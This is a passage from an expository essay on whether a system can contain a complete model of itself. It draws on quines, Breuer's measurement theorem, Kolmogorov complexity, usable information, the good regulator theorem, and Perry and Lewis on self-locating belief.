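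However, a program that can answer each question does not necessarily have all the answers at once. If reading a cell takes one step, reading all 1,000 takes 1,000 steps, and the first cells may have changed before the program reaches the last. The program could keep most of the cells from changing by suspending its other work while it reads, but the cells that control the reading would still change.

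A snapshot avoids some of this by recording an earlier state. A system that uses 1,000 cells can copy them all into 1,000 spare ones. The copy is a complete description of the system as it was before the snapshot, but the system now uses 2,000 cells. A second complete snapshot, which includes the first, brings the total to 4,000, and the tenth brings it to more than a million. (The system could save space by not copying its old snapshots again.)

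By the recursion theorem, a program can also obtain its own code. If it is deterministic and takes no input, it can run that code from the beginning to reconstruct any earlier state, including the contents of its memory. If it takes input, it also needs a record of that input. In special cases, a program can give a complete description of its future state. For example, it could print a report that every cell in its memory will hold 0 in one second, and then erase its memory, leaving only the printed copy of a correct report.

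A system cannot bring a record of its history up to the present, whether by snapshots or replays, if recording each step takes longer than the step itself. *Physical unknowables* recounts how Karl Popper made this point using the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy*. Shandy can publish two volumes of his autobiography a year, but they cover much less time than he took to write them, so he falls further behind as he writes. A program that needs two steps to record each step of its history will be 500 steps behind after 1,000 steps and 500,000 behind after a million.

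An external replica, such as the text on the robot's board, can be as detailed as anyone likes, but S does not contain it.

### Measuring the present state from inside

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or at random. An observer therefore cannot measure the quantum correlations between herself and an outside system.

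*Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains the theorem by noting that whatever an observer learns must show up in the observer's own state. The observer therefore can't distinguish two states of the whole system if its own state is the same in both. At least one such pair exists whenever the system contains more than the observer. *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem* attributes this to the observer having fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways of varying, than the whole system.

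In the toy example, S has sixteen cells and therefore 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible states, while M has eight cells and only 256 states. When M is in state 10110010, R could hold any of 256 patterns, and M's state does not determine which one.

Now suppose that the design of S guarantees that M always copies R. Only 256 of the 65,536 states can then occur, one for each pattern, and each can be identified from M because M is different in each. This doesn't violate Breuer's theorem, which concerns all the states of the system, including those in which the copying has failed. But if a fault can flip a single cell of R, S may be in a state where M holds 10110010 and R holds 10110011. The contents of M are the same in that state as in the one where R also holds 10110010. So the guarantee that M is accurate has to come from how S works, because even a perfect self-model can't contain it.

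The theorem does not apply to quines because a quine has to describe only one state correctly, whereas Breuer's observer must be able to register whichever state the system is in. The clerk's quoted line is the same whether the first line begins with "Write" or "Type", so it correctly describes only one of the two programs.

Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, includes this requirement in his definition of perfect observation. An observer observes a property perfectly only if it gives the right answer for every state the observed system might be in. Otherwise a device stuck on "yes" might count as perfect about half the time without observing anything. A quine resembles that device because its output is also fixed, although its author has made sure that the output is correct.

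Aerts then uses a diagonal argument, in which giving an answer makes that answer wrong, to show that no observer can perfectly observe its own state. For example, suppose a device answers yes by turning on its only lamp and no by leaving it off. If someone asks whether the lamp is off, either answer is wrong. More memory would not fix this, so the obstacle is separate from the shortage of states in the eight-cell toy.

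Measurement can also disturb the thing measured. Svozil shows in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* that if measuring a property always changes it, there is some self-measurement that no procedure can carry out. In classical physics, the disturbance can in principle be as small as the observer likes. His example is a very light pendulum that measures a very heavy one coupled to it. In quantum mechanics, the measuring device and the object must exchange at least one quantum, which limits how small the disturbance can be. A quine is unaffected because it carries its description from the start and measures nothing.

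Fields and colleagues' theorem about meta-level components also depends on measurement. In their model, a finite system exchanges information with its environment across a boundary. To interpret the bits at the boundary, the system needs a physical standard of comparison, much as someone measuring a table needs a metre stick. They call this standard a quantum reference frame. The machinery that implements a frame generally has many more parts than the number of bits the frame reads.

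The proof follows from this mismatch. A frame cannot access enough bits to count its own parts. Without that count, it cannot determine its own structure, so it cannot work out how many bits it reads or how it would respond to every possible input. It also cannot determine the responses of another frame in the same system, because it cannot access all the bits that frame reads. Adding a supervisor to watch the first frame does not solve the problem, because the supervisor is more machinery of the same kind. Fields and colleagues infer that one part of a system cannot deliberately change another part into a specific form, because it cannot establish the other part's current form. They conclude that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory" in humans and in every other system.

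The first step of the proof is about counting by inspection. A number is much shorter than the collection it counts, so a machine with 200 parts needs only eight bits to store the number 200. Even if the machine can't discover that number by examining itself, its designer could have stored it. In the word-counting program, for example, the clerk looks at eleven words but gives the correct total of twenty-two because the program's author made the two lines match. Fields and colleagues assume that a system must learn about itself through its own measurements, and quines do not meet that assumption.

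"Confabulatory" therefore seems too strong for a description that is correct by construction. Their related conclusion, that systems cannot in general test their own self-models empirically, does apply to quines. If someone adds a word to the first line of the word-counting program, the clerk will still answer twenty-two, and he will not be able to detect the mistake from the second line.

Fields and colleagues also consider a system that has been given its own program. They cite Rice's theorem, according to which no general procedure can determine from a program's text what function the program computes. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether its output is always longer than its input. This limits what a system can learn from a complete description of its code, but it doesn't make the description incomplete. Many individual programs, including the clerk's, are still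 easy to understand.

The results fit together once we separate the things that a self-model might describe.

| What S describes | Can the description be complete? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Its own code | Yes | A quine can use one copy of the text twice |
| Learned parameters that no longer change | Yes | A programmer can treat them as part of the code |
| A past state | Yes | S can store a snapshot if it has spare memory, or replay its history if it has its code, a record of its inputs and enough time |
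| Its full present state, if the design guarantees that M matches R | Yes | M differs in every state that can occur, though S cannot confirm the guarantee from M alone |
| Its full present state, whatever that may be, measured from inside | No | By Breuer's theorem, some states of S look the same to any observer within it |

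## What a redundant self-model makes usable

A computer can multiply two prime numbers of 1,024 binary digits each in a fraction of a millisecond. The product N has about 2,048 binary digits, and it determines both primes, because every whole number has only one set of prime factors. A very short program can find them by trying to divide N by 2, then by 3, then by every larger number until one divides it exactly, but it may need close to 2¹⁰²⁴ divisions. Much faster methods exist, but no published one would let classical computers factor a well-chosen N of this size in a useful time.

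Suppose that R holds N, and M holds the smaller prime. An engineer who has written down R can describe M as "the smallest factor of R above 1", so M adds no entropy and almost no Kolmogorov complexity. But if S needs that prime to open a lock, it can read it from M at once, while finding it without M would take impractically long. Neither measure captures this difference, because both ignore running time. *Two heads are better than two tapes* makes a similar point about the theorem that any two strings are about equally helpful in describing each other. The theorem compares the lengths of programs and implies nothing about how hard it is to compute either string from the other.

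### Counting steps as well as bits

The simplest repair is to put a time limit on the program. The time-bounded complexity of a string x, written Kᵗ(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. With no limit, it equals K(x). If the program may also read N, it can print the smaller prime using only the few instructions for trial division, provided it has unlimited time. If it has to finish within a trillion trillion steps, every known program must carry hundreds of the prime's own digits. So M is worth almost nothing without a deadline and hundreds of bits with one. (Nobody has proved that a short, fast program does not exist.)

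Time-bounded complexity still assumes that someone has already found the best program. A pseudorandom generator, for example, might stretch a secret seed of 256 random digits into a million digits that look random. The generator and the seed make a short program that prints the million digits quickly, so the digits have low time-bounded complexity. But someone who sees only the digits has no practical way to find the seed. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that time-bounded complexity doesn't capture how random the digits are to such an observer.

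Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the observer instead. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. Each rule f looks at some data x and gives a probability to every possible answer y. Then

Hᵥ(Y | X) = the smallest average of log₂(1/f[x](y)) that any rule f in V achieves,

Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X).

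Hᵥ(Y) is the same average when the observer guesses without seeing x. The usable information, Iᵥ(X → Y), is the number of bits by which X improves this observer's predictions of Y. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information, the amount by which knowing X reduces the entropy of Y.

In the eight-cell toy, R can completely determine the answer to a question while giving an observer inside S no usable information about it. Suppose R is equally likely to hold any of its 256 patterns, and the observer wants to know whether it holds an even number of 1s but has time to read only seven cells. Before he reads any, his best guess is 50%, which leaves him with log₂ 2 = 1 bit of uncertainty. After he reads seven, the answer still depends on the eighth, so his best guess and his uncertainty are unchanged.

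A single extra cell, M, could record whether the number of 1s in R is even. M would add no entropy, because R determines it, but it would raise the usable information from 0 bits to 1, which is all the observer wanted to know. An exact copy of R, the case that best suits the redundancy argument, would not help him, because seven cells chosen from the two rows can show him at most seven of R's eight digits.

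The data processing inequality, a theorem about Shannon information, says that no computation on X can increase its mutual information with Y. Xu and colleagues show that computation can increase usable information. Their example is a message encrypted with RSA, a cipher whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring numbers like N. Someone with unlimited computing power could convert the encrypted text to plain text or the reverse, so both have the same mutual information with anything a reader might want to predict. But for a reader who can only process ordinary language, the encrypted text contains almost no usable information, and decrypting it creates some.

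The gain depends on the observer as well as on M. If he had time to read all eight cells, he would learn nothing new from the parity cell. How M encodes its information also matters. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) considers an observer limited to linear predictions, meaning weighted sums of the data. If a representation encodes Y in a highly nonlinear form, it can contain a great deal of information about Y but very little that this observer can use.

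On average, usable information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require that the observer can always ignore X. But it can be negative in a particular case, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes. Suppose the parity cell is wrong 10% of the time and the observer knows this, so he gives its answer a probability of 90%. On average, he gains about 0.53 bits. But whenever the cell is wrong, he has given the true answer a probability of only 10%, so his log loss is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, compared with 1 bit without M.

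### Separating structure from noise

Usable information depends on a choice of question, which was parity in the toy. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that does not need one. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises

(length of P) + (average of log₂(1/P(X))).

They call the length of the chosen program *epiplexity*. It measures the structure that an observer with this much time can find in the data. The second term, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to that observer. A row of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, and a row that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either. The million pseudorandom digits have a Shannon entropy of only 256 bits. But if secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved, the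 digits have a time-bounded entropy close to a million bits and an epiplexity close to zero for any observer limited to efficient methods.

To test whether computation can create structure, Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update together under a rule that sets each cell's next digit from its own digit and those of its two neighbours. They started from random rows of 64 cells, ran 48 updates, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the final row almost perfectly, so there was little structure or noise to measure. Under rule 30, they made no progress, which indicates noise without structure. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three rules are almost equally simple, and all the runs took the same number of updates.

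The experiment did not involve self-models, but it suggests when a summary is worth keeping. Suppose the first row is the present state of S, and S has to predict the final row without running every update. Under rule 15, S can find a shortcut so easily that it hardly needs M. Under rule 30, a summary of regularities would be useless, and M would have to store the final row itself. Under rule 54, M could hold regularities that take a lot of computation to discover but little to apply.

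The order of information also affects what a model learns from it. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the final position first. Both formats have the same Shannon information. With enough computing power, the games were harder to predict when the position came first, but the models learned more structure from them. There was no such difference when the models had little computing power.

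Epiplexity does not show whether the structure is useful for anything S needs to do. It is also hard to measure. Finzi and colleagues estimate it by training neural networks, and their quicker method usually gives figures several times higher than their more rigorous one.

### A number that a full copy does not reveal

With enough time, S could have worked out the prime factor, the parity and the final row from R. But S may be unable to work out some other facts about R, such as its Kolmogorov complexity, K(R), however long it runs.

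S could try to find K(R) by running all the programs shorter than R side by side. Whenever one of them prints R, S learns that K(R) is at most that program's length. But some shorter program may still be running, and S has no general way to tell whether it will ever print R. *Algorithmic Statistics* notes that a method for computing the complexity of any string from the string itself would also solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding which programs eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve this problem.

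In 1974, Péter Gács showed how little help the string can be. Bauwens and Shen (2012), in *Complexity of complexity and strings with maximal plain and prefix Kolmogorov complexity*, give a sharper version of his theorem. For every length n, there is a string x of that length for which

K(K(x) | x) ≥ log₂ n − c,

where c is a constant and the left side is the length of the shortest program that can work out K(x) from x. Since K(x) is roughly n at most, anyone could write it down in about log₂ n bits. For these strings, having x therefore saves at most a constant number of bits. If R has a million cells, log₂ n is about 20.

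Bauwens and Shen use a board game to prove that, for some strings, no short program can work out the length of the string's shortest program from the string itself. The board has n rows and one column for each of the 2ⁿ strings. White puts a token in row i of a column to claim that the string has a program of length i. Black can kill the token by placing his own lower in the same column, which means he has found a shorter program. He can also kill it by blackening its cell, which means he has found a short program that works out i from the string. There are too few such programs for him to blacken more than half of any column. Each time he blackens White's cell, she moves down to the next free one, so eventually he has to use a token. White then starts on another column. Black has only 2ⁿ − 1 tokens, one fewer than there are columns, so at least one white token survives. A program can follow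 White's strategy, so her claim about that string is true up to a constant. Black never blackened the token's cell, so no short program can work out i from the string.

Suppose M holds K(R), the length of the shortest program for R. Anyone who has that program can find M by measuring its length, so *Algorithmic Statistics* concludes that R and M together have almost exactly the same complexity as R alone. M is therefore redundant in the shortest description of S. But the rule by which R determines M is not computable, and if R is one of Gács's strings, no short program can compute M from R, even with unlimited time. In that case, M is new information to someone who has every digit of R.

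The practical loss is small. For most strings, K(x) is close to n, so S could usually estimate it fairly accurately, and even in the worst case the missing fact is only about twenty bits long. It is also hard to see how a real system would get such an M, because its builders would face the same obstacle.

### Exact copies and summaries

Suppose S wants to know whether it will run out of memory during a job. It can run an exact copy of itself through the whole job, which takes a billion steps and always gives the right answer. Or it can look the job up in a table of past jobs, which takes a hundred steps and gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. If a mistake costs L steps of lost work, the average costs are

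- exact copy: 1,000,000,000
- summary: 100 + 0.01 × L

The two are equal when L is about 100 billion steps. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, S should use the table unless a mistake would waste more than about 100 seconds.

S can often do better by combining the table and the copy. Suppose the table marks 5% of jobs as doubtful and gives unmarked wrong answers for only 0.1% of all jobs. S could then run the copy only for the doubtful jobs, for an average total of about 50 million steps plus 0.001 × L.

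| Cost of a mistake (steps) | Always run the copy | Always trust the table | Run the copy for doubtful jobs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 10 million | 51 million |
| 100 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | 150 million |
| 1 trillion | 1 billion | 10 billion | 1.05 billion |

These figures leave out the steps needed to make the table. If S compiled it from a thousand full runs, it spent a trillion steps, and it has to use the table about a thousand times to save that many. The figures also assume that the error rate stays at 1%. If someone changes S's program, the table may become much less accurate without any sign of it. But errors do little harm when S can check the answer. If M holds the wrong prime factor of N, S can find the mistake with a single division.

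Unlike the table in this example, an exact copy lets S answer questions that nobody thought of when making the copy, and test changes before making them to itself. But a copy that runs no faster than S cannot predict S's next step before S takes it, so S has to rely on a summary or some other shortcut for that kind of prediction.

Some people object that complete self-models are therefore a distraction. Real agents cannot model the rest of the world perfectly either. They rely on good abstractions, and the agent itself is just one more thing to have abstractions about. Someone who starts thinking about her own thinking can predict, without following each thought, that she will get nowhere and eventually become hungry. Similarly, a program could move itself to cheaper hardware without simulating what it will do next.

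This seems right about most of what agents need in order to act. It leaves open how an agent finds good abstractions and how it notices when one has stopped working. In the memory example, S can learn that its table is wrong 1% of the time only by comparing the table with full runs or with what later happens. (Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements that a reasoner has not yet proved, deals with a related problem.)

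### Whether good control requires a model

Summaries are useful, but that doesn't mean any system that controls itself well has to contain one. The theorem in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) may seem to prove that it does, but the proof uses "model" in a very weak sense that doesn't require a summary.

Conant and Ashby consider a regulator and a regulated system that together produce an outcome. Regulation succeeds when the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. Suppose a heater has two settings, and the outside air is either cold or warm. On cold days, the high setting brings the room to 20° and the low setting to 10°. On warm days, the high setting brings it to 30° and the low setting to 20°. A heater that runs high on cold days and low on warm ones keeps the room at 20° every day, so the entropy is zero. If it sometimes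 ran low on a cold day, the room would sometimes be at 10° and the entropy would rise.

The proof generalises this. If a regulator responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it can always lower the entropy by favouring one of them. So in an optimal regulator, all the responses to a given event must lead to the same outcome. The simplest optimal regulator picks one response for each event, so its behaviour is a function of the system's behaviour. This function is all that Conant and Ashby mean by a model. For the heater, the function is the rule "high when cold, low when warm".

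In the terms of the redundancy argument, Conant and Ashby's theorem is that if M regulates R, the simplest optimal M behaves as some function of R. M's behaviour is redundant for anyone who knows that function, but it need not be isomorphic to R. If one heater setting suits every kind of weather, the function is constant, and no one can learn anything about the weather from the heater's behaviour. The theorem also does not require M to represent itself, because Conant and Ashby define the regulated system as everything except the regulator. They concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. For example, a heater that also clicks at random keeps the room just as steady as one that doesn't.

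John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the title and summary of the original paper perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. People usually take "making a model" to mean reconstructing the system's variables internally, but an optimal regulator need not do that. Wentworth offers a modified theorem in which an information bottleneck (a limit on how much information can reach the regulator's decisions) forces the best minimal regulator to build an internal model. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the original definition is so permissive that it covers systems that use no internal model, which would make the theorem no evidence that agents need one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. *From Maps to Metabolism*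 (2026) still presents the theorem as proof that every good regulator must contain a model, although it denies that containing one is enough for consciousness.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state that the two always stay in once they are there. For each agent state, an observer can list the environment states that occur with it in that set and treat the list as what the agent believes. They prove that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives sensor readings, much as a person's would when reasoning from the same evidence.

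They accept that such a model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer has to attribute the same belief to it at all times, and they see no need to take that belief seriously. A detective's beliefs change as he eliminates suspects, so a model of him is much more informative. In both cases, the observer chooses what to count as the agent and its goal, so the model depends partly on the observer's interpretation.

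The theorem also covers systems that regulate themselves, such as an animal that keeps its own temperature steady, but it still guarantees only a model of the environment. The animal could satisfy the theorem with beliefs about the weather and none about itself.

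## Why a copy of oneself is not yet knowledge of oneself

Every system is isomorphic to itself, because matching each part with itself is one to one and preserves every relation. So if isomorphism were enough for self-knowledge, a stone would know itself completely. The redundancy argument also applies to the stone, because anyone who has described it needs no further bits to describe it again. A brain is likewise a lossless copy of itself, but its owner knows very little of what is in it.

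Having a separate part to serve as M, the self-model, would not by itself give the stone self-knowledge. Two bricks from the same mould may match almost perfectly without either being a model of the other, and a wall built from those two bricks has no knowledge of either half.

### What makes M a model of R

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem for isomorphism. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. Newman (1928) replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that we would then know almost nothing about it, because any collection of things can have any structure compatible with their number.

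For example, suppose M in the eight-cell toy reads 10110010, and we know only that *some* relation gives its target the same structure as M. The target could be the eight planets. If we match the cells to the planets in order from the Sun, Mercury, Earth, Mars and Uranus get a 1 and the other four get a 0. We can then call two planets "akin" if they have the same digit. "Akin" relates the planets exactly as "holds the same digit as" relates the cells, so M is isomorphic to the planets. By the same method, M is isomorphic to any eight teacups, and to an R that holds only 0s, so we can exclude only collections that don't have eight members.

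"Akin" is an artificial relation. Newman considered excluding such relations, which he called fictitious because their only property is that they hold between the things they hold between. But he thought a genuine relation could usually replace them. For example, if we have named four events *a*, α, β and γ, the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" connects *a* to each of the others and nothing else. Requiring the relation to be important wouldn't help, because Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations when we know only which things they connect. He concluded that Russell had to allow that we know at least one relation directly, such as being causal neighbours.

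Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, our knowledge does shrink to how many things there are. On the second, we know a definite structure, which is far from trivial, but we still don't know which objects have it. The second reading leaves M with the same problem, because nothing about M's structure makes it a model of R rather than of the planets.

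We avoided this problem earlier by specifying which relations counted. But for M to be a model for S, something in S has to specify them.

A causal connection between R and M isn't enough to make M represent R. If a wire runs from each cell of R to the matching cell of M, then M depends on R and not on the planets. But M also depends on its power supply, which it doesn't represent. A causal connection also can't explain how M could be wrong. If a stray particle flips M's first cell, R and the particle together cause M's new state. If M represented whatever caused its state, it would represent that combination correctly. To call the new digit an error, we need a reason to say that the cell was supposed to follow R.

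S's use of M can supply the reason. Suppose R's cells are valves, with 1 for open and 0 for closed, and a controller closes every valve that M lists as open before S fills a tank. If M's first digit is flipped, M reads 00110010, and the controller leaves the first valve open. The tank leaks, so M was wrong. Use also determines which code M is in. If M holds the complement, 01001101, and the controller closes the valves marked 0, M works just as well. The two criteria can conflict, though. If M gets its digits from R but the controller operates the valves of the machine next door, it is unclear which machine M represents.

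Another suggestion is that M needs a reader to interpret it. An outside engineer can read M as a record of R, but she could also read it as a list of planets. If the reader is inside S and its interpretation is just another row of cells, Newman's problem arises again for that row. The problem doesn't arise if the reader acts on the digits, as the controller does, but then reading M is a way of using it.

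### The shopper and the two gods

Even if M is connected to R and S uses M to control R, S may not realise that M describes S itself. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry recounts making this kind of mistake in a supermarket. He followed a trail of sugar up one aisle and down the next, trying to find the shopper with the torn sack and tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker each time round, and eventually Perry realised that he was the shopper.

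Perry correctly believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, without realizing that he was that shopper. He stopped only when he came to believe something he would express as "I am making a mess". An indexical is a word such as "I" or "now", whose reference depends on who says it and when. Perry called this "I" essential because replacing it with a description would no longer explain why he stopped.

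More detailed descriptions don't help. If Perry had believed that the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi was making a mess, he would have checked his own cart only if he also believed that he was that philosopher. If he had forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different store, the description might have been false, while "I am making a mess" would still have been true. Seeing himself might not have helped either. Perry imagines seeing the messy shopper in mirrors at the ends of the aisle without recognising himself. He could point and truly say "He is making a mess", and then speed up to catch him.

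*Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis 1979) describes an extreme case of this kind of ignorance. Two gods live in the same world and know every proposition that is true of it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. If they found out, they would learn something, but it would not be a new proposition, because they already know every true one. If a god thinks he is equally likely to be either one, his entropy is zero about which world he is in and log₂ 2 = 1 bit about which god he is.

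Lewis thought the example was surely possible, though he suggested that the gods' trouble might be that they see every part of their world equally well, and so can't identify the perspective they see it from. People usually have more evidence of who and where they are. Lewis discusses another of Perry's characters, the amnesiac Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in the Stanford library and reads both his own biography and a detailed account of the library. Lingens can't work out who he is from the books alone, but he can also see what is around him. If the books convince him that only Lingens, in aisle five on floor six, is in that perceptual situation, he can work out who and where he is. Lewis points out that Lingens's beliefs about his surroundings were already self-locating, so his self-locating knowledge did not come from the books alone.

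A complete self-model has the same limitation as Lingens's books. Suppose two machines, A and B, run the same deterministic program and store the same complete description of both machines. (The description can cover its own copies by the method that quines use.) The description includes the fact that A is leaking oil and B is not. A leaking machine ought to switch itself off. If the program uses only the description, it has the same input in both machines, so either both switch off or both keep running, and one of them does the wrong thing. Adding serial numbers to the description doesn't help, because the program can't determine from the description which number belongs to the machine it is running on. But if each machine had a sensor that detected leaks from its own casing, one bit from it would be enough for the program to do the right thing in both.

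An engineer who has written down the complete state of both machines has nothing left to record. So the redundancy argument can be right about the number of bits even though neither machine knows which one it is.

### Facts, abilities and ways of believing

Lewis and Perry agree that the gods and the shopper are not missing a further fact about the world, but they describe what is missing in different ways. For Lewis, to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Someone who believes a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. Everyone in such a world has that property. But only one god has the property of living on the tallest mountain, so he can know everything about his world without ascribing that property to himself.

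Perry distinguishes what someone believes from the state he is in when he believes it. All the shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same state, which leads them to check their carts, but each has a belief about a different person. Anyone can believe of John Perry that he is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in that state. In Perry's example about time, a professor who has known all morning that a meeting starts at noon gets up only when he realises that it starts now. He believes the same thing throughout, but in different ways, which lead him first to prepare, then to move and, if he is late, to apologise.

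Perry also considered the view that there are propositions that only one person can grasp, or that people can grasp only at one moment. He had no conclusive argument against this view, but he saw no need for such propositions. He seems right, at least about the two machines. An engineer who knows how they work can predict everything they will do, so it is hard to see what private fact about A her description leaves out.

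Millikan (1990), in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, denied that guiding action generally requires an indexical. She argued that agents can often act without taking into account the relation between an indexical and the thing it refers to. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, replied that many critics had misunderstood him, and that he had meant indexicals are essential for conveying certain information. Suppose Jane runs out of her office, telling her colleague Fred that the committee meeting starts "now". If she had said "at noon", Fred would not have known why she was running. But Jane doesn't need an inner word for "now" to run. Neither Millikan nor Perry thinks that agents need an inner "I", so their disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest.

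Some philosophers think self-location is just an instance of the more familiar Frege puzzle, in which someone admires Cicero and despises Tully without realising that they are the same man. Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, disagree, partly because objective information alone can resolve a Frege puzzle but not a puzzle about self-location. The example of the two machines supports their view. Learning that Cicero is Tully gives someone all the information he was missing, but A and B already have every sentence of that kind and still can't tell which of them should switch off.

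### Wiring that identifies the system

If self-location is an ability or a way of holding a belief, an engineer should be able to build it into a machine. Perry took the subject to an artificial intelligence conference in *Self-Knowledge and Self-Representation* (1985). *Perry on Self-Knowledge* (Van Leeuwen, 2012) explains the theory that Perry developed over several papers. In this theory, a person has a *self-notion*, a way of thinking about herself that receives information from sources that are normally about her, such as pain and the feeling of her posture, and motivates actions that normally affect her. When she feels pain in her shoulder, she can't be wrong about whose shoulder hurts, in the way she could be wrong about whom she sees across the street.

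In Van Leeuwen's example, an amnesiac John Perry hears an airport announcement calling John Perry to the counter at gate 27A, but stays in his seat. He has one stock of information about a philosopher called John Perry, and another about the person who is sitting there, can see the sign for 27A and has a white beard. Eventually he notices that the two overlap too much for it to be a coincidence. Once he connects them, he can use everything he knows about John Perry as information about himself.

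Not every agent needs a self-notion. A cat that pounces on a mouse has to know how far away the mouse is, and this is partly information about the cat. But Van Leeuwen argues that the cat doesn't need to represent herself to use this information, because her eyes always show her distances from where she is.

Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, give a similar account of an imaginary robot called JP-B4, which is leaking oil. Its database includes the rule that leaking robots need repair. To get a robot repaired, JP-B4 runs a routine that finds the named robot, grabs it and tows it to the shop. If the sentence "I am leaking oil" enters the database, JP-B4 will search for a robot called "I" and probably report that it can't find one.

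Suppose a programmer changes the routine so that JP-B4 drives itself to the shop when the name is "JP-B4", and tows the named robot otherwise. The sentence "JP-B4 is leaking oil" now has the right effect, although it doesn't contain the word "I". The robot could also have a language system that converts "JP-B4" to "I" whenever it speaks. It would then use "I" correctly in conversation, even though the word plays no part in getting it to the shop.

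Anderson and Perlis use this example to define self-representation. A token, such as a name in the database, is a robot's self-representation if the robot represents things with it, the token represents that robot, and any action the robot directs at the token's bearer is directed at the robot itself. "The only bearded philosopher in the market" meets the first two conditions for Perry but not the third, because deciding to stop that philosopher would not make him stop. They also mention reports of patients with brain damage who, when told to put cream on their faces, put it on the mirror.

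The robot also has to record the leak under the right name. If JP-B4 looks down and sees oil running down a metal torso, it still needs to know whose torso it is. This threatens a regress, because any clue that identifies the torso as its own seems to require some earlier knowledge of which robot it is. One solution is to measure all positions from the robot and store whatever it learns about the object at the centre under "JP-B4". That works for a fixed sensor, but a robot with a movable camera first has to know where the camera is relative to its body. It might also have to search for its own arm and work out whether the arm it finds is attached to the object at the centre.

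Joint sensors avoid much of this trouble. Each one measures the angle of a joint in a single robot, so a designer can have its readings arrive already labelled "JP-B4". The robot never has to determine whose arm the reading is about, which ends the regress. Anderson and Perlis call this basic grasp of oneself the *essential prehension*, and say that it consists of rules for sorting information, not of judgements. They illustrate the difference with someone who wakes up in a laboratory controlling a robot body. Even if she firmly believes that such a transplant is impossible, the body will still seem to be hers.

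M does not need to describe this wiring. *Self organization and Self governance* compares an agent's self-representation to a map that acts as a ship's control centre. Some machinery converts instrument readings into the ship's position on the map, and other machinery converts commands into motion, but the map need not show any of it. If machine A had a leak sensor connected directly to its off switch, it would switch off at the right time without using its complete description. The description becomes useful when A has to do something more complicated, such as order a replacement valve. A then needs to connect its sensor readings to the entry for A, which lets it use everything in that entry as information about itself.

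The wiring can also be wrong. If a technician swaps the wires from the two leak sensors, B will switch off and A will keep leaking. Anderson and Perlis describe a similar danger for a team of rescue robots that share all their beliefs and perceptions. A train is coming towards one robot, and another is standing still to avoid a tiger. If the robots don't keep track of whose belief is whose, the first may stand still in front of the train. Even a person's certainty that her own shoulder hurts depends on nerves that run from that shoulder to her brain, which is why Perry says that such information is only *normally* about oneself.

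A robot can sometimes detect faulty wiring by comparing its senses. If JP-B4's camera and joint sensors give different positions for its arm, it has evidence that something is wrong. But the mismatch alone doesn't show whether the camera or the joint sensors are at fault, or whether the arm on camera belongs to another robot.

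## Whether the argument applies to human minds

People seldom have JP-B4's trouble working out which body is theirs, but they know far less about their own workings than an engineer knows about a robot's. Suppose S is a woman's brain, M is whatever she can consult about herself, such as her beliefs about her moods, habits and reasons, and R is the rest of the brain. For M to be redundant, a simple rule must determine it from R. For M to describe R fully, it must also be large enough and up to date. A human brain does badly on nearly all these conditions.

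### Checking a brain against the conditions

Some of M comes from other people. She may believe that her first word was "duck" because her mother told her so. If no other trace of that word survives in her brain, an engineer who has described R needs extra bits to describe this belief, as the auditor did for the joining dates on the staff list. She also believes that she snores, because her husband told her. Someone could work that out by examining her throat, so whether this belief adds information may depend on whether S is her brain or her whole body.

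She also can't look up the strength of a connection between two of her neurons by introspection, the way a program can look up what is in cell 417 of its memory. So she can't have made M by copying R, and has to build it from what R produces, such as feelings, memories, remarks and actions. Each brain probably also stores what it learns in its own way, which would make the rule connecting R with M long and different for every person, like the patternless order of the scrambled copy.

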